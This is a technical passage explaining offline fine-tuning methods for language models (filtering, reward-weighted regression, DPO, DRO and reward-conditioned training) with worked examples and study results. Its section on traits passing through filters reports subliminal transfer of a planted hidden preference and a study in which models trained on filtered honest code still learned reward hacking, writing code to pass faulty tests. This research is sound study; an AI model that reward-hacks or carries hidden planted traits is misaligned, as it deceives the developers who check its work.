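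A fixed threshold suits a score with a stable meaning, such as the fraction of tests that a program passes. The threshold may keep very few answers or nearly all of them, so the trainer has to count the remaining answers before training. A percentile rule fixes the size of the training set in advance and works with any score scale, but it keeps the same share of answers even if all of them are bad.

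Best-$k$ rules keep every prompt in the training set, including those with no acceptable answer. They also weight answers differently from a threshold, which treats all passing answers alike. Suppose the trainer draws $n$ independent answers to each prompt and keeps only the best. If no two answers tie, an answer's target probability is its probability under the data policy times $n\,q^{\,n-1}$, where $q$ is the share of the data policy's answers that score lower. This factor increases with $q$ across the whole range. With four samples, it is 0.004 for an answer better than only 10% of the others, 0.5 for a median answer, and 2.9 for one better than 90%.

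A pass/fail check matches the 0/1 reward in the bound, but it scores an elegant correct solution the same as a clumsy one. A trainer can favor the elegant solutions by applying a best-$k$ rule to the answers that pass.

### What the rejected answers could have taught

If a trainer keeps a quarter of 100,000 answers, 25,000 remain. Training for as many steps as one pass over the full set then takes four passes over the remaining answers, and this repetition makes it easier for the model to memorise particular wordings.

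Rejected answers don't affect the model. A correctness filter would produce the same training file whether one person or a thousand answered "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital, so the file doesn't show that this answer is wrong or that the mistake is common.

The waste is greatest when responses are long. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps, and a single bad edit can make the whole run fail its tests. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) found that whole-run filtering discards 61% of the roughly 25,000 runs in SWE-smith, a public collection. In 20 runs they read by hand, at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes.

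They therefore filtered steps instead of whole runs. A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, read 5,000 failed runs and labelled each step good, unnecessary or harmful, at a cost of $660. They did not tell it which runs had failed. During training, harmful steps had a loss weight of 0 and all other steps a weight of 1. The harmful steps stayed in the input of the model being trained, so that model could learn to recover from errors without learning to make them.

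The student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| The same 10,000 runs, with harmful steps masked in all of them | 29.4% |

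Whole-run filtering gained 2.4 points over training on everything, and step filtering gained 3.7. More surprisingly, training on failed runs alone (second row) raised the student from 7.0% to 28.5%, so most of the improvement came from learning how a stronger model works on such problems, whether or not it succeeded. Whole-run filtering discards these failed runs.

Step filtering beat whole-run filtering by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. Slinko and colleagues also found that two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, nearly as much. To check the effect, they repeated the training on failed runs alone, three times without masking and twice with it, and masking added 1.1 points. Students trained with either whole-run or step filtering solved 45.8% of problems at least once in seven attempts. Step filtering seems to have made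 the student more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, without increasing how many it could solve.

The critic's labels were also poor. On 444 hand-labelled steps, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. This may explain the last row of the table, since masking flagged steps in successful runs would remove many sound ones. A better critic might raise the gain, and so might weights between 0 and 1, which Slinko and colleagues did not try.

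### Filtering in current training pipelines

Model reports from 2026 usually call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, even when a different model wrote the responses. They describe it as one of several training stages.

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (*Marathoner*, 2026) use filtering to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They wanted an agent that could work on software tasks for hours, so they had a stronger model, Kimi K3, attempt tasks built from real changes to GitHub projects. A run earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and they fine-tuned their model only on runs that earned 1. They ran Kimi K3 in three different agent programs so that their model would not depend on the conventions of one.

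Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model that reasons about images for robots, with filtering between two rounds of reinforcement learning. The model from the first round wrote four reasoned answers to each query. The developers kept an answer only if it reached a reward threshold set for its type of task and a language model judged its reasoning coherent and grounded in the image. They also favoured queries on which the surviving answers agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. About a million examples remained.

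The developers then trained the clean pretrained checkpoint on the filtered answers instead of continuing with the model that had generated them, because reinforcement learning had narrowed that model's range of answers. Filtering let them transfer the model's reasoning without narrowing the range of answers.

Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, apply a pass/fail filter to conversations. A student model tries to solve a mathematics problem while a teacher model that knows the answer guides it. Only conversations that end in a correct solution enter the training set, and the loss covers only the student's turns. Cook and colleagues filtered once and found that online reinforcement learning on the same task did much better.

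### Prompts with no good answer

Filtering depends heavily on coverage. If $Z_t(x)$ is zero, the prompt $x$ contributes nothing to the loss, and the model's behaviour on it depends on what the model learns from other prompts.

Long tasks make this more likely. Zhang and colleagues built their hardest tasks by joining five ordinary ones, and a run succeeds only if it passes the tests for all five. If the teacher solved each part 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole chain only 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see an advantage in the filter here, because a successful run also shows that the task is solvable. However, the filter removes tasks that are merely too hard for the teacher along with faulty ones, because it cannot distinguish between them. In their pipeline, the student gets another chance at the hard tasks during the reinforcement learning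 that follows.

### Traits that pass through the filter

Filtering also assumes that the score covers everything that matters about an answer. Under $\pi_t$, kept answers have the same relative frequencies as in the data policy, so any property unrelated to the score remains as common as it was before filtering. If 30% of the answers flatter the user and the score is unrelated to flattery, 30% of the kept answers will flatter too. A person reading the kept answers could notice flattery, but some traits can't be detected from any single answer.

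Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the design. A teacher model receives a hidden instruction to love cats, then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. A student that starts from the same model trains on the remaining answers, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training. The filter in the original number experiments removed 23–38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

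*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) suggests why the filter fails. It replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws from the distribution of first numbers in the teacher's answers, which removed any information carried by particular sequences. Across four traits and three versions of a small model, this artificial data still transmitted 40–92% of the effect. Much of the effect therefore came from how often each number appeared, which a filter that judges each answer separately cannot detect.

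Testing the student for the teacher's trait afterwards may not reveal the problem either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait instead.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. It was strongest when that set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment with wolves as the favourite animal, the word appeared in 8.9% of answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards, when the test used the same system prompt as training. With an empty system prompt, it appeared in 12.9%.

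Other evidence comes from similar settings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), for example, also trained its student models with LoRA. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a study in which a trait passed between models of different architectures through ordinary language but not through numbers.

These experiments planted the trait deliberately and checked only the format of the answers. They show that a filter can miss a trait, but not that filtered datasets usually contain one. Trainers commonly get better samples by using a special prompt, which they then remove from the training data, and the risk is more concrete in that case.

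ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout tested this case in the LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). The undesirable trait was reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes a faulty test instead of solving the stated problem. They sampled solutions under a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every solution that hacked, and trained on the honest ones without the prompt. The trained model hacked more than before, although every answer in its training data was correct.

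Here the trait was partly visible in the reasoning. In an analysis added to the paper later, 50% of the reasoning traces before the final answers mentioned a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. The filter checked only the final code, but the loss also covered the reasoning. The training set had only 146 examples, and the prompt was chosen to produce the problem. Even so, the result supports checking the reasoning as well as the answer, as Tencent's developers did. This would not catch everything, because many of the traces looked innocent.

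Azarbal and colleagues have since used the same mechanism in the opposite direction. They generate answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train the model on those answers under a more permissive prompt, so that the good behaviour carries over to a setting where the model might otherwise misbehave.

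## Weighting every answer by its reward (reward-weighted regression)

A threshold treats all the answers above it alike. In the earlier example of three answers with rewards of 3, 1 and −1, filtering left the best answer only a third as likely as the second-best, because the data policy wrote it less often. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all three and multiplies each answer's loss by a weight that grows with its reward:

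$$L_{\text{RWR}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Any positive, increasing function of the reward would give better answers more weight. The exponential comes from an objective very close to the one PPO maximises.

### From a penalised reward to a weighted loss

Take a single prompt, and look for a policy that earns a high reward but stays close to the data policy $\pi_D$, at a price of $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence:

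$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D)$$

For now, let $\pi$ be any distribution over responses, whether or not a neural network could produce it. The solution is the data policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_D(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

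$Z(x)$ is the normaliser, which makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why $\pi^*$ is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_D) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Putting this into the objective makes $\pi_D$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_D) \;=\; \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. For the three answers, with $\beta = 1$:

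| Policy | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Reward −1 | Expected reward | KL from data policy | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data policy | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, $t = 0$ | 25% | 75% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Weighting, $\beta = 1$ | 66% | 27% | 7% | 2.17 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

Weighting makes the best answer the most likely one, but the bad answer survives at 7%.

A language model still has to learn $\pi^*$. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$ would require an average over the model's own answers, and so new samples at every update. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, therefore swap the two distributions and minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The only part of this that depends on the model is $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log\pi_\theta]$, the ordinary next-token loss on answers from $\pi^*$. No such answers exist, but the data policy's answers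 can replace them if each one carries a weight of $\pi^*/\pi_D$:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;=\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The probability $\pi_D(y \mid x)$ cancels out of the weight, so the trainer doesn't need to know how likely the author was to write a given response, which would be impossible to know for text written by people.

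Swapping the distributions changes nothing if the model can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, since both divergences are then zero at the same point. When it can't, the two objectives lead to different approximations. The original direction lets a model concentrate on some of the good answers and ignore the others, while the swapped one heavily penalises a model that gives very low probability to any answer the target contains. Mu and colleagues prove that close to the target the gap between the two divergences shrinks with the cube of the distance, so it is negligible there, but the proof is of little use for a small model that never gets close.

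### The anchor is whoever wrote the data

PPO penalizes the policy for moving away from the SFT model. RWR penalizes distance from the data policy, which is whatever produced the training answers, and uses the SFT model only for its starting parameters. In Mu and colleagues' work, the SFT model is also the data policy, because it wrote all the training answers. Hu and colleagues took only a third of their answers from the SFT model, so their target is the mixture of people and models that wrote the answers, weighted towards high reward.

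Suppose people wrote the answers to the question about Australia's capital, and half of the answers were "Canberra" and half "Sydney", while the model already outputs "Canberra" 95% of the time. With rewards of 2 for "Canberra" and −1 for "Sydney" and $\beta = 5$, the weights are 1.49 and 0.82. A model that fits the weighted data perfectly outputs "Canberra" 65% of the time, so training has made it worse even though the correct answer had more weight. The same objective with the model itself as the anchor would have raised the figure to 97%.

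As $\beta$ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes plain SFT on the whole dataset, including the bad answers. This is reasonable if the answers are better than the model's own, but not if they are worse, as with the UltraFeedback answers that nearly halved a Llama model's win rate. A large $\beta$ therefore doesn't necessarily keep the model near the SFT model, as a large KL penalty does in PPO. A trainer who wants to stay near the SFT model should sample the answers from it.

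### What happens without the normaliser

The derivation gives a weight of $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$, but the simple loss leaves out $Z(x)$. For one prompt, the simple loss equals

$$-\sum_y \pi_D(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; Z(x)\,\Big[H(\pi^*) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\Big]$$

The filtered loss has the same form, with the pass rate in place of $Z(x)$. The target for each prompt is still correct, but a prompt whose answers score highly gets more weight. Prompts A and B show how much more. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of dataset-wide scores in their 2023 comparison, where reward weighting did poorly.

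| Answer | Dataset-wide score | Weight, $\beta = 1$ | Weight divided by $Z(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.53 | 4.61 | 1.71 |
| A2 | 1.09 | 2.98 | 1.11 |
| A3 | 0.65 | 1.92 | 0.72 |
| A4 | 0.22 | 1.24 | 0.46 |
| B1 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 1.71 |
| B2 | −0.65 | 0.52 | 1.11 |
| B3 | −1.09 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| B4 | −1.53 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Prompt A's share of the total | | 85% | 50% |

Without the normaliser, the worst answer to the easy prompt gets 50% more weight than the best answer to the hard one. Raising $\beta$ to 5 lowers prompt A's share to 59%, but it also makes the weights within each prompt more equal. If the data policy gives the four answers equal probability, the best one has a target probability of 43% at $\beta = 1$ but only 28% at $\beta = 5$, barely above its initial 25%.

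A better remedy is to subtract a constant $c(x)$ from all the rewards for a prompt. This divides all of that prompt's weights by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, which changes their total but not their ratios. Choosing $c(x) = \beta\log Z(x)$ restores the derived weights exactly. Subtracting the prompt's mean reward works equally well for A and B, whose answers have the same spread, but it leaves some imbalance when spreads differ. With $\beta = 1$, two answers that score 2 above and 2 below their mean have an average weight of 3.76, while two that score 0.5 above and below average 1.13.

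Uncentred rewards are riskier here than with a filter, because a reward model leaves an offset undetermined for each prompt and reward-weighted regression exponentiates it. An offset of 1 multiplies a prompt's total weight by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Estimating the normaliser

$Z(x)$ is easy to estimate from several answers to the same prompt. Mu and colleagues sample $K$ conversations for each prompt and average $\exp(R/\beta)$ over them, where $R$ is the conversation's total reward. The weights for each prompt then average 1, and no weight can exceed $K$. With only one answer, the estimate equals that answer's own $\exp(R/\beta)$, so every weight becomes 1 and the method reduces to SFT.

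Richemond and colleagues get around this by learning the normaliser. They train a baseline network $V(x)$ alongside the policy, and its ideal value is $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is an average over the reference model's answers. Information from similar prompts can then make up for the missing samples.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) write in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that weighted imitation should in theory compute the normaliser, but they cite earlier work in which approximating it hurt performance. Both their paper and the work they cite deal with simulated robots, which choose from a continuous range of actions, so the normaliser is an integral. An average over eight sampled answers is much easier to get right, and the 85% share in the example shows how large the error can be without it.

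### Normalised weights against online training

Mu and colleagues tested the normalised loss on conversations in which a model has up to five attempts at a mathematics problem and, after a wrong answer, receives a short message such as "Incorrect. Please think again." They sampled all the conversations before training two models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The figures below are the percentages of problems solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

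| Method | Qwen, maths | Qwen, general | Llama, maths | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8 | 57.9 | 32.3 | 63.8 |
| SFT on five-turn conversations | 46.7 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| Online reinforcement learning (UFO) | 48.5 | 71.8 | 39.9 | 72.3 |
| Reward-weighted (DRIFT) | 49.5 | 71.5 | 41.2 | 70.1 |

Offline weighting matched online training on mathematics and used about as much training compute as SFT. The general benchmarks are less informative because many of their questions are multiple choice, and a model that learns not to repeat a rejected option can reach the right one by elimination. Mu and colleagues found online training especially good at suppressing repetition and saw Llama guessing in this way, which may explain why online training led on these benchmarks.

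The best setting they tried was $\beta = 0.1$. A correct first attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failed conversation earns about 0, so the success gets about 22,000 times the weight of the failure. With such extreme weights, the method works almost like a filter that gives each solved problem the same total weight. But it gives early successes more weight than later ones, which earn a discounted reward. It also trains on problems with no successes, because their weights average 1 like those of any other problem and the published algorithm doesn't remove them.

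Mu and colleagues applied the weight only to the last response in each conversation. All the earlier responses in a successful conversation were wrong, so giving them the conversation's large weight would have trained the model to make mistakes before correcting them. The derived loss covers the whole conversation, but weighting only the last response gave higher accuracy on the benchmark where they compared the two.

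### A second derivation, with the reward itself as the weight

A weighted loss can also come from an argument with no KL penalty. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, the NeurIPS version of the conversation study described under data preparation, extend the lower bound behind filtering from right-or-wrong rewards to any reward that is never negative. The proof is the same, except that it multiplies the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$ by the reward:

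$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[r(x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[r(x,y)\,(1 - \log\pi_D(y\mid x))\big]$$

That step is valid only if $r$ isn't negative, which is why the condition is needed. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the model, and maximising the rest is supervised fine-tuning with each answer's loss multiplied by its raw reward.

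As with filtering, the bound is exact when the model matches the data policy, so a model that raises the bound above its value at that point must earn more reward than the data policy. As in the first derivation, the guaranteed improvement is over the people and models who wrote the data, and the model may still be no better than the SFT model.

This version has no $\beta$, but the zero point of the reward has a similar effect. Rescaling the rewards of 3, 1 and −1 to run from 0 to 1 gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the best answer's target probability is 40%. Adding 2 to each reward instead gives weights of 5, 3 and 1 and a target of 25%. If all the rewards lie between 9 and 10, no answer outweighs another by more than about 11%, and the method is nearly the same as SFT.

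The same proof works for the exponential weight, because $\exp(r/\beta)$ is always positive and can replace the reward. RWR then raises a lower bound on the expected value of $\exp(r/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is small, the highest-scoring answers account for most of that value.

Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that weighting examples doesn't require access to the training code. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model only by uploading examples. These customers can still apply a weight of 2.3 by including an example three times with probability 0.3 and twice otherwise.

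### Raw weights against filtering and DPO

Mukherjee and colleagues compared this loss with filtering on the same data, so theirs is one of the more useful tests of whether weighting adds anything. They took 500 tasks from each of six datasets, which covered science and general-knowledge questions, database queries and mathematics tutoring. In each conversation, a scripted teacher asked the Llama model to solve a problem, then to think harder, then to give a final answer. GPT-4o scored the conversations, and its overall score was the reward. They ran every experiment twice, with and without asking the model to write out its reasoning between special tags ("thinking mode").

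The filtering baseline, STaR-GATE, fine-tunes on the highest-scoring conversations. A second version adds distillation. Two other baselines use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, either for the final answer alone or at each step. Averaging the accuracies they report over the six datasets gives:

| Method | Thinking mode | Standard mode |
|---|---|---|
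| Original model | 28.6% | 34.6% |
| DPO on final answers | 56.0% | 49.1% |
| DPO at each step | 56.3% | 48.6% |
| Filtering | 57.3% | 64.1% |
| Filtering with distillation | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| Raw reward as weight | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Reward normalised for each task | 65.9% | 66.2% |

In thinking mode, raw weighting beat filtering by 6 points on average, with gains of 9 to 11 points on three of the datasets. In standard mode the two were level. Standard errors on the individual accuracies are mostly 2 to 4 points, so the thinking-mode gains are probably real. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that weighting wins because filtering and DPO discard information about the size of the reward, but that explanation would apply equally in standard mode, where weighting had no advantage over filtering.

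The gains over the original model are harder to interpret. On ARC, a set of science questions, the original model's accuracy in thinking mode was 38%, against 70% for the filtered model. Yet GPT-4o rated them almost equally on choosing the right answer, at 7.3 and 7.5 out of 10. The automatic check probably didn't recognise the form of many of the original model's correct answers. If so, all the methods were partly teaching formatting. In 5 of the 12 experiments, GPT-4o also gave the model trained on raw weights a lower overall score than the original model, even though that score was the reward.

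Weighting did most clearly worse than DPO in mathematics tutoring. In standard mode, the model trained with raw weighting solved 6% of the problems and the DPO model solved 21%, although GPT-4o scored the weighted model's conversations higher (2.4 against 1.9). Weighting trained the model towards the reward as intended, but the reward gave more credit for good explanations than for correct results.

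Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the ARC comparison with Claude 4 Opus as the judge. The two weighted models again scored highest, at 6.3 compared with 4.3 for DPO. Several figures in the filtering row are identical to those in the GPT-4o table, so this check is better evidence for the comparison with DPO than for the comparison with filtering. The study used no human judges.

### Subtracting a value estimate

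Weighting by the raw reward gives a mediocre answer to an easy prompt more weight than a good answer to a hard one, as the exponential does without its normaliser. The usual correction is to subtract an estimate of the reward that the prompt normally brings. Reinforcement learning calls the difference the advantage:

$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

Mukherjee and colleagues credit Peng and colleagues with the exponential form, which weights each answer by $\exp(A/\beta)$. For a prompt with several answers, $V(x)$ can be their mean reward, and subtracting it is the per-prompt centring described above. For a prompt with one answer, a learned $V(x)$ can be subtracted instead.

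*Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to apply the idea to whole responses from a language model. Its method, A-LoL, first fine-tunes a reference model on the training data. The reference model then answers a set of validation prompts, and a small network on top of it learns to predict the rewards for those answers. The network's predictions serve as $V(x)$ for the training prompts. A-LoL discards every training answer with a negative advantage and weights the rest by the advantage itself rather than its exponential.

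If the value estimates for prompts A and B were their mean rewards, 2.5 and −1.5, A-LoL would keep A1, A2, B1 and B2. A1 and B1 would each have an advantage of 1.5, three times that of A2 and B2. The method filters answers using a separate threshold for each prompt, then weights those above it.

A-LoL also multiplies each weight by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the ratio of the current model's probability for the answer to the reference model's. The exact gradient of the expected reward contains this ratio when the reference model generated the data. The lower bound of Mukherjee and colleagues sets it to 1, which is correct only at the start of training. The ratio can vary greatly for long responses, so Baheti and colleagues clip it to a narrow range around 1. One of their variants omits the ratio, so it doesn't need the reference model's probabilities.

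In tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on a benchmark of helpful and harmless dialogue, the A-LoL variants earned about the same average reward as DPO. Their results varied less between training runs, their responses were more diverse, and human judges rated them the most helpful and the safest. This 2023 result shows that a value estimate can make both filtering and weighting work on data with one answer per prompt.

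### How a bad answer loses probability

Positive weights lower the probability of a bad answer only by raising the probability of better ones, as in the "Sydney" example. If training could adjust each answer's probability freely, an answer would become more likely when its share of the prompt's total weight was larger than its current probability, and less likely when it was smaller.

In the example of one right and one wrong answer, "Sydney" has about 5% of the weight when $\beta = 1$. The loss pulls the model's probability of answering "Sydney" towards 5%, so training lowers that probability if it starts at 50% and raises it if it starts at 2%.

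If "Sydney" is the only answer in the data for that prompt, its weight of 0.37 slows the learning, but a model that trains for long enough will still say "Sydney" every time. Filtering would have dropped the prompt. RWR therefore does more damage than a filter on prompts with no good answer. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes this worse by raising the weight from 0.37 to 1.

Competition also affects answers that aren't in the data at all. They lose probability as the recorded answers gain it, whatever their quality.

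### Offline methods that push bad answers down

The obvious way to use bad answers is to give them negative weights, but the loss for such an answer has no minimum. It keeps falling as the answer's probability approaches zero, so training never has a reason to stop. DPO avoids this by comparing answers. It starts from the same closed form as RWR, but with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of the data policy. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and the normaliser cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

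$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

which directly raises the preferred answer $y_w$ and lowers the rejected answer $y_l$. The push weakens as the gap between them widens. DPO needs pairs, though, and as Srinivasan and Knottenbelt note, it records only which answer won and not by how much.

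Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), the method of Richemond and colleagues, needs only one scored answer per prompt. It keeps the normaliser as the learned value $V(x)$ and minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the same equation:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2$$

If an answer scores 2 below $V(x)$ and $\beta = 1$, training lowers its probability to 13.5% of what the reference model gave it, and no further. This target is relative to the reference model regardless of which policy generated the data, as long as that policy can produce the same responses. Unlike RWR, DRO needs the reference model's probabilities and a second network.

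Penalizing bad answers doesn't always improve training. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) studied weights of $r - V$, where raising the baseline $V$ puts more emphasis on penalizing bad answers. They proved that training improves the policy if $V$ is no higher than the expected reward. In their experiments with language models on reasoning tasks, training on data from another policy went better when it relied more on good answers than on bad ones.

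To normalise the weights, Mukherjee and colleagues subtract each task's mean reward, which puts the weights at the limit of that guarantee. The normalised weights gave the best average accuracy on three-step conversations. On ten-step conversations they reached 60%, against 87% for raw weights, which are never negative, but the standard errors of 13 and 9 points suggest that the test had only about 15 tasks.

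## Putting the reward in the prompt (the Decision Transformer approach)

DPO and DRO use bad answers by training the model to make them less likely. Reward-conditioned training teaches the model to imitate bad answers as well as good ones, with each answer's reward given in the prompt.

### How the Decision Transformer works

To prepare a recorded run for training, Chen and colleagues first replace each reward with the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

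$$\hat R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

A run with rewards of 0, 2 and 1 has returns-to-go of 3, 3 and 1. Chen and colleagues replace rewards with returns-to-go because an action should depend on the reward still wanted, which past rewards don't show. The run then becomes the sequence $(\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots)$, where $\hat R$ is a return-to-go, $s$ a state and $a$ an action.

Returns, states and actions each pass through their own linear layer, which turns them into vectors the transformer can take as input. The transformer receives the last $K$ steps as $3K$ vectors, and at the position of each state it predicts the action that came next. The loss covers only the action predictions. Chen and colleagues found that the model did not also need to predict states and returns.

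At test time the operator chooses the initial return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward received, so a target of 3 falls to 1 after a reward of 2.

One test in the Decision Transformer paper shows how much the reward label adds to imitation. An agent has to pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and open a door in a third, and it earns a reward only at the door. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 1,000 random runs, plain imitation succeeded 1.4% of the time and the Decision Transformer 71.8%. Imitating only the successful runs did almost as well, at 69.9%.

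### One answer and one tag

For a single response to a prompt, the return-to-go is just the reward, so one tag is enough. Hu and colleagues put the user's prompt first, then the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then a tag containing the normalised reward to one decimal place, and finally the response. The loss covers only the response, so the model isn't trained to predict the reward. At inference, the serving program inserts the same kind of tag with a chosen number.

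The tag has to come before the response, because the model predicts each token from the tokens to its left. A tag placed after the response would train the model to grade answers instead of writing answers of a requested quality. The tag can come before or after the prompt. Putting it after the prompt lets the program process a long prompt once and reuse the result with several tags. If the tag comes first, the model's internal representation of the prompt can also depend on the requested quality.

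### What the model learns, by Bayes' rule

The data contain pairs of an answer and its reward. For a given prompt, the probability of such a pair can be written in two ways. One starts with the answer and then asks how likely the reward is, and the other starts with the reward and then asks how likely the answer is:

$$\pi_D(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y) \;=\; P_D(r \mid x)\,\pi_D(y \mid x, r)$$

Dividing by $P_D(r \mid x)$, the share of the data policy's answers that earn reward $r$, gives the distribution that a perfectly fitted model reproduces:

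$$\pi_D(y \mid x, r) = \frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)\,P(r \mid x, y)}{P_D(r \mid x)}$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the same formula for the general case with many steps. Like filtering and weighting, conditioning multiplies the data policy by a factor and rescales the result. The methods differ only in the factor. For the earlier prompt, whose three answers have probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% and rewards of 3, 1 and −1, the targets are:

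| Method | Factor | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Reward −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, $t = 0$ | $\mathbf{1}[r > t]$ | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Weighting, $\beta = 1$ | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| Conditioning on 3 | $P(3 \mid x, y)$ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditioning on 1 | $P(1 \mid x, y)$ | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A fixed reward model gives each answer a single score, so the factor is 1 for answers with exactly the requested reward and 0 for all others. The model then imitates the data policy restricted to answers with that reward. Its KL divergence from the data policy is $-\log P_D(r \mid x)$, which is 2.3 nats if one in ten answers has the requested reward and 6.9 nats if one in a thousand does. In the example, the divergence was 0.92 nats for filtering and 1.06 for weighting.

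The loss for one prompt shows where the training effort goes:

$$-\sum_{y,r}\pi_D(y \mid x)P(r \mid x,y)\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x,r) = \sum_r P_D(r \mid x)\Big[H\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid x,r)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_D(\cdot \mid x,r)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,r)\big)\Big]$$

Each reward level contributes to the loss in proportion to how often it occurs. In the example, only a tenth of the loss comes from answers with reward 3, although those are the only ones a user would ask for. Training on the other answers helps only to the extent that it also improves the model when it is given the high tag.

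### Numbers, quantiles and attributes

A tag with one decimal place divides the rewards into groups 0.1 wide. If the normalised rewards of 100,000 answers followed a bell curve, about 4,000 answers would carry the tag 0.0, 540 the tag 2.0 and 44 the tag 3.0. Coarser rounding puts more answers under the highest tags but mixes better and worse ones. An advantage of numeric tags is that pretraining has already exposed the model to numbers, so examples tagged 2.4 can influence its answers at 2.5.

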